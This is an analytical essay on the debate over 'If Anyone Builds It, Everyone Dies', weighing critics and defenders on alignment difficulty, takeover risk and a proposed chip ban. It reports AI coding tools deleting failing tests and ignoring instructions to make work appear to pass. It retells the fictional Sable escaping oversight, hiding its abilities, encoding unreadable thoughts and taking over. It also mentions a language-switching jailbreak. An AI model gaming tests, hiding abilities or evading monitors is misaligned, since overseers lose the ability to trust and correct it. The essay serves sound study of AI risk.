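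Cheating on coding tests is a better example for the book's defenders, because customers dislike it and companies have good reason to stop it. A programmer who commented on Harms's rebuttal said that within half an hour, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would typically ignore clear instructions several times and do something dubious to make its work appear to pass. The programmer said it had improved since an earlier version but would still try to delete failing tests.

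Another commenter called this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, one of the clearest cases of alignment proving tricky. AI companies knew about it before they released several models in 2025 but could not fix it in time. The commenter also cited unwanted behaviour in Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic could only patch case by case, without necessarily knowing the cause. But the commenter didn't think any of these problems had been extremely hard, and was unsure whether they resembled the failures that would matter in a far more powerful AI.

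Collier, who comments on LessWrong as suspected_spinozist, thought companies could solve reward hacking if they made it a priority. She said that developers had fixed Sydney and MechaHitler by technical means, and that extreme flattery was a predictable result of a company's conflicting incentives. Since some models encourage delusions much less than others, she thought a little work with current methods would fix most of that problem too. She concluded that the record gives little reason to fear that alignment is technically too hard, and more reason to fear that people will fail through laziness or a desire for power.

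In Collier's explanation, the company's decision to release a model it knew was faulty matters more than the difficulty of fixing it. That would still be bad news, because a company that does this may do it again when the fault is deadly. But it would not support the claim that no one can solve the technical problem.

She also identified a disagreement that explains much of the confusion over these examples. Some people think developers must get alignment perfectly right, so even minor odd behaviour worries them. Others worry about scheming and deception, and don't think it matters much for safety if a model bizarrely misunderstands an instruction. Collier found both views defensible. On the second view, a model that deletes a test to hide its failure is more worrying than Sydney was.

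### How well alignment training worked in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behaviour learned in training to fail in new situations. By 2026 researchers had better evidence on whether it does. In May 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. One test put the models in fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training them on similar dilemmas improved their scores on this test but not on separate audits of their behaviour.

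Other kinds of training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the test was a very different situation, in which the model itself was tempted. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

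This is some of the best evidence for Collier's side. The researchers experimented on existing models and found a kind of training that carried over to unfamiliar situations. But the first result helps Yudkowsky and Soares, because a developer that looked only at the test would have thought the obvious remedy had worked.

Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This favours the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to have this weakness. It does not show that the models have alien goals underneath, since their good habits may simply be inconsistent.

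Lindsey's update also bears on the claim that nobody can read what training has produced. Lindsey reported that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and that the team has turned to safety work that could prove useful within eighteen months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Researchers can therefore read some of what training has produced, but far from all of it. Vaniver had also noted, as the book does, that seeing that an AI is having bad thoughts doesn't tell anyone how to build one that doesn't have them.

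METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) addressed the wider question of whether current models are safe. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

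METR's best guess fits Collier's view that people can still study these systems at an acceptable risk. But its reason, that the systems have limited ability, fits the book better. That protection shrinks with each more capable model, and a low rate of hostile behaviour among today's chatbots does not replace it. Still, METR concluded that Anthropic's report was not enough to rule out misalignment in Claude with confidence, not that Claude is misaligned.

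## The takeover story, the claim of certainty and the proposed ban

METR thought today's models pose little danger mainly because their abilities are limited. In chapters 7 to 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable whose abilities exceed those limits.

### The story of Sable

In the story, a company named Galvanic has just finished training an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable differs from earlier AIs in three ways: it has a long-term memory like a person's, it performs better the more machines it runs on, and it reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic sets it to work overnight on a collection of mathematical problems, using 200,000 GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI) for sixteen hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If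 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many words.

During the night Sable starts to think in ways its makers did not foresee, and safeguards that worked on earlier models fail. It escapes and later causes a pandemic in several waves. As people become fewer and weaker, they rely more and more on AI, and Sable ends up in control. The technology becomes exotic only after that. *Book Review*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, recounts an ending in which fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people and the oceans boil away.

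Collier mocks the story for including "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond", an old favourite of Yudkowsky's. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms points out that these machines play no part in the takeover, because Sable has full control of the planet before it builds any. The intelligence explosion, which the first version of the review placed at the centre of the plot, also plays no part in the takeover. The corrected review says that fast takeoff plays a major role, which is easier to defend because Sable goes from a night's work on mathematics to world power within months.

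One of the problems Sable is given is the Riemann hypothesis. Sable could prove it that night but holds back, because a proof would attract too much attention. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, so one of Sable's fictional abilities now exists. This settles very little, because Yudkowsky and Soares never suggested that skill at mathematics would be enough for a takeover, and the absence of one therefore doesn't refute them. A proof from an AI also can't show whether the AI is hiding other abilities.

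Clara Collier returned to the story in the comments under Harms's rebuttal, writing that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. She took this as proof that the plot needs a radical discontinuity. A commenter replied that Sable just has more of the general ability it had before, which is to keep looking for ways to solve a problem until one works.

The same commenter thought that every sentence in Collier's list of what was new about Sable might be false. In the book, AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024. Galvanic's engineers designed Sable's method of reasoning in numbers, so Sable did not invent it overnight. Collier had counted one technical advance, but the story relies on three, and the commenter considered these normal for a new generation of AI.

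Collier partly conceded, saying she knew the story had some continuity with earlier models but had meant to pick out the discontinuities. She still maintained that Sable develops a way of encoding its thoughts that its makers did not expect and cannot read. Another commenter agreed that she had a detail wrong but thought the corrected version supported her point just as well, because a sudden gain in ability still breaks the oversight tools. Her first critic also granted that Sable's success in steering its own training was a new and in some sense discontinuous ability. So the story does contain a jump, but a smaller one than Collier described.

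Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told the takeover story with slower progress in AI. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, they sketch a version in which AI improves slowly and people patch each fault as it appears. It is "mostly fine" until an ordinary Tuesday, when the world passes the point after which the AIs would win if they acted together. AI in Context also removed several of Sable's special features from its video, to show that a scaled-up version of today's models might be dangerous enough. Both versions are coherent, but neither gives a reason to think that the patches would fail.

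Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that an AI's "deep capabilities" will eventually beat the "shallow tricks" that hold it back. Collier objected that safeguards described as shallow will of course fail against abilities described as deep, but that this is "just a decision about how to use adjectives". She wanted to know what a deep solution would look like and how anyone would recognise it. She also asked why superhuman technical skill should arrive together with long-term planning and a drive for power, and why all the copies of Sable stay loyal to one another throughout.

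Her critic had already quoted an example from the book, in which companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse certain requests, but users found in 2024 that asking in Portuguese could still get round the refusals. The example suggests a testable definition of "shallow", which is that a safeguard recognises only the forms that bad behaviour has taken before. Some of the training in Anthropic's 2026 experiments was shallow in this sense, and some carried over to situations quite unlike those it was built for. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case how deep a safeguard goes, as Collier had said. Her critic replied that very capable people have worked on these problems for years and keep being surprised. That is a good reason to expect more failures, but it doesn't show that every future safeguard must fail.

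Collier also called the story "a parable, not an argument". Yudkowsky and Soares more or less agree, since they write that their case rests on the arguments in Part I of the book.

### Whether intelligence is enough to win

Collier's doubts about takeover go beyond the Sable story. Besides the resistance an AI would meet, she points to obstacles that intelligence may not be able to overcome. Her main example is biology. The biologists she asked were all extremely sceptical that anyone could do the kind of engineering found in takeover stories without many rounds of experiments, which take a long time to set up. Computer simulations may be too crude to replace these experiments, and the necessary data may not exist. She suspects that persuading people and predicting events have similar limits.

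Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They concede part of it, agreeing that an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would spend much of its time waiting for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car that is ten times faster cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

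But they argue that a clever enough mind would find ways to reduce the waiting. It could get more out of existing data, run many quick tests at once in place of one slow one, or prepare for several possible answers and skip the test. They cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years with improved methods. They also cite Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers first tested the theory on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful thinker could have accepted it sooner.

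The examples support a modest version of the claim. Einstein could rely on old observations because they happened to contain the answer, and Collier's biologists doubt that the existing data in their field contain theirs. The genome project finished two years early but still took thirteen years. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the need for experiments is probably a much weaker constraint than people assume. An AI that nobody had noticed could also take the time to run experiments.

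The defenders answer more broadly that an AI would not have to rely on biology, or on any single plan. In *The title is reasonable* (2025), Arnold praises the story for how it handles human countermeasures. Whenever these rule out some of Sable's options, others remain, and Sable probably tries all of them to see which works best. Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that several people found the story absurd for the opposite reason, because Sable has to work so hard. They expect people would simply put such an AI in charge.

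Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the story made a statistical error. The AI has to decide on biological weapons, its blackmail has to succeed, and the authorities have to miss everything. Marcus argued that such a series of improbable events is very improbable as a whole. Mowshowitz replied that Sable has backup plans, so it could fail at many of these steps and still succeed. He accused another reviewer, who writes as Nostream, of something like a "conjunction fallacy fallacy", which means treating one chain of events as the only dangerous one and concluding that everyone is fairly safe if any step in it fails.

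Suppose, using invented numbers, that disaster requires five independent premises to be true and that each has a probability of 90%. The probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone can therefore be fairly sure of each premise and still be far from sure of the conclusion.

Mowshowitz's point is that having several routes to disaster makes it more likely. If there are three independent routes, each with a 59% chance of leading to disaster, all three fail only about 7% of the time, so the probability of disaster rises to about 93%. But the probability is lower if the routes share premises. Perhaps three of the five premises apply to every route, including the premise that nobody has learned to align the AI by then, and only two concern how the AI wins. The three shared premises are all true about 73% of the time, and adding routes cannot raise the probability of disaster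 above that.

Mowshowitz therefore has a good answer to Marcus, who objects to the plot. The answer is much weaker against Collier, because she also doubts the premise, shared by every route to takeover, that people will learn too little about alignment beforehand.

### Certainty and the title

Collier thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends its title literally, treating everyone's death as inevitable if superintelligence is built. In the comments, Harms agreed with her main point, that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that superintelligence would kill everyone. Harms would be surprised if the book brought any reader to Yudkowsky's level of confidence. The hope was to persuade people that the danger is extreme and worth acting on. Harms suspected that Collier was criticizing the book for not being a watertight proof, when it was offering an argument.

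Another commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares meant something in between, that the outcome is obvious unless people learn something new and surprising. Collier answered that the book presents doom as inevitable, quoting its line "If anyone anywhere builds superintelligence, everyone everywhere dies". Someone else reminded her that the claim is about building it soon, without unprecedented preparation.

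Arnold's defence of the title depends on this kind of condition. The claim in the text covers only a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. Arnold argues that people who expect that understanding to improve dramatically are not contradicting the claim, even if they think they are. Arnold is less confident than the authors, putting the chance that everyone would die at about 60% and the chance of some unrecoverable catastrophe at about 80%. But Arnold sees no exaggeration in the title, because the authors sincerely believe it. Arnold would have thought a 1950s book called "Nuclear War Would Kill Us All" mistaken, but its author still reasonable.

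The conditions make the title easier to defend but can make it less informative. One commenter expected superintelligence to arrive only after people have had enormous help from lesser AIs, and asked whether the claim still applies if a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans have each spent a hundred years on alignment. The authors have to explain why all that work would fail if the claim does apply; otherwise it may be true but of little use for predicting what will happen. Arnold admitted to having slid somewhat between a narrow claim and a broad one. Shlegeris makes the same complaint about the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, writing that its authors often state the title with its conditions and often imply it without them. Harms called the defence that the book is only discussing current techniques "dumb", arguing that what matters is how good people will be at alignment when the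 time comes.

Yudkowsky and Soares disclaim complete certainty in the online supplement, though not on the cover, so Collier was wrong to attribute "absolute certainty" to them. They compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, who could still end up paralysed, but nobody stops to mention this. The comparison explains the tone well. But the shout makes sense only because everyone can agree that the vial contains poison, and the critics dispute how deadly superintelligence would be.

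Yudkowsky was already confident before the book. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Some of that confidence comes from experience. Arnold quotes a passage from the supplement about workshops MIRI ran with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, on how to build an AI that accepts correction. Nobody had a really good idea. Arnold thinks the book should have mentioned this, because readers will wonder why its authors are so sure. It would have helped, but the failure of a few workshops is weak evidence about what a much larger effort could do, and the supplement itself says that the world has put far less effort into the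 problem than into string theory.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, replied to Arnold that the authors seem to be defending a probability above 98%, on a question too complex and poorly understood to justify such confidence. He considered a figure above 20% highly defensible, and high enough to support many of the book's conclusions. He expected thoughtful readers to find the higher number easy to attack, and was sad to see a good warning left open to this.

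Some of the book's supporters were troubled more by how its sympathetic critics wrote about it than by its confidence. The writer Aella, whose comment Mowshowitz reprinted, imagined a man who publishes a book about an asteroid heading for Earth. His fellow scientists don't dispute its path but complain that he ignored their argument that it is 20% slower. Aella wanted such reviewers to begin by saying that they too are very worried about the asteroid. Harms had likewise hoped that *Asterisk* would get the details right and help the cause.

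Collier wrote in the review that she cares less about whether the book raises awareness than about whether its arguments are solid. That is a reasonable standard for a critic, and Piper similarly wrote in The Argument that the only question that matters is whether the book is right. Aella's comparison also assumes that the scientists agree about the asteroid's path, while Collier's disagreement is closer to doubting whether it will hit. But Aella was right that a reader can't guess how alarmed a critic is, and Collier came to think she should have said more about how alarmed she was. One of the people who argued with Arnold sensibly said that a writer can take the alarm for granted on LessWrong, where nearly everyone shares it, and concentrate on the disagreements, but should state it when writing for the public.

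### The eight-chip limit

Collier writes that "details matter" because slightly different stories about AI takeover call for different research and different laws. If doom is inevitable, the only option is to make sure nobody builds superintelligence, but if it is merely possible, people have to compare risks and consider how other advanced AIs might help contain a dangerous one.

Certainty and support for a ban are less closely linked than this suggests. Mowshowitz would add only the word "probably" to the title, yet he doesn't endorse the ban. Nanda thinks that a risk of 20% would justify many of the measures in the book. A person who puts the risk that low could still support a ban if no less drastic measure would reduce the danger nearly as much. Yudkowsky and Soares need their near-certainty to rule out the less drastic measures.

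The proposed monitoring would cover anyone with more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024. Eight Nvidia H100s, at around $30,000 each, would have cost about $240,000 in mid-2025. Few individuals own that many, but when Collier wrote, companies used tens of thousands of these chips to train a leading model. She said mainstream AI safety organisations believed the authors' policies "can't be implemented and would tank the global economy if they were".

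Harms could not see how monitoring chips would have this effect. Nvidia's share price would fall, and other technology companies' share prices probably would too, but share prices reflect hopes for the future. Missing out on new wealth is different from becoming poorer. Everyone could keep using the AI they already have, and the supplement proposes exceptions for medical AI under proper oversight.

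Several commenters thought the cost would be larger. One estimated that more than 10% of the S&P 500's value and perhaps 20% of American economic growth depended on AI. On those figures, a ban on further development would cause a market crash and possibly a small recession in the United States. The commenter was unsure whether this would amount to tanking the global economy, and others disagreed about the phrase. Somebody pointed out that Redwood Research's own plan, which they understood would stop AI progress later until alignment is solved, might cost nearly as much.

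Another commenter worried more about growth than about share prices, arguing that losing a couple of percentage points a year is a very large sacrifice when most people in the world are still poor. Growing two points less each year would leave the world about a third poorer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. The commenter still thought a ban was plausibly worth it.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we consider monitoring separately from the ban. Counting chips and inspecting data centres would cost little. Banning their use to build better AI could cost a great deal, though the estimates in the thread fall well short of a global collapse. Harms answered the charge mostly as if it were about monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the whole programme would be expensive, and compare its cost to that of fighting the Second World War.

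Whether governments could enforce the limit depends on how small a group of chips they need to find. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends monitoring computing power because large-scale AI development takes big clusters and data centres, which are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Inspectors could begin at once if they had access to the buildings, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But eight H100s fit in a single server, and to find those, governments would have to track chips from the factory. This is feasible for new chips because very few companies make them, but harder for chips already sold.

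Collier also thinks the authors believe that computing power would be largely irrelevant once an AI could improve its own code. Harms had never heard anyone at MIRI seriously say this, and it would be an odd belief for people who want to limit chips. *Why a research ban?* instead says that better algorithms are "just as deadly as better hardware". If people could one day train a powerful AI on ordinary computers, any limit on chips would become more intrusive and less effective. The authors therefore also want to outlaw publishing new AI algorithms, and guess that this would deter 99.9% of people.

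Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence on this in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A 2025 American export rule had used that number to define the frontier, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, so a law using the same threshold would have missed some of the leading models of 2026. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* anticipated the problem and advises governments to treat such thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny and to keep updating them.

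The limit of eight chips is far stricter, but it would weaken in the same way. Eight H100s, each running at half its peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, would need about 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient every year. If that continued for four years and applied equally to small clusters, the same eight chips could train an equally capable model in about seven months.

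This is a rough calculation, and the trend might not hold at such a small scale. Kaplan still regards computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on chips would also slow the search for better algorithms. But the calculation shows why Yudkowsky and Soares can't rely on monitoring hardware alone. Their limit would stay effective only if governments also suppressed research that a few people can do with pen and paper, a part of the proposal that Collier's review doesn't mention.
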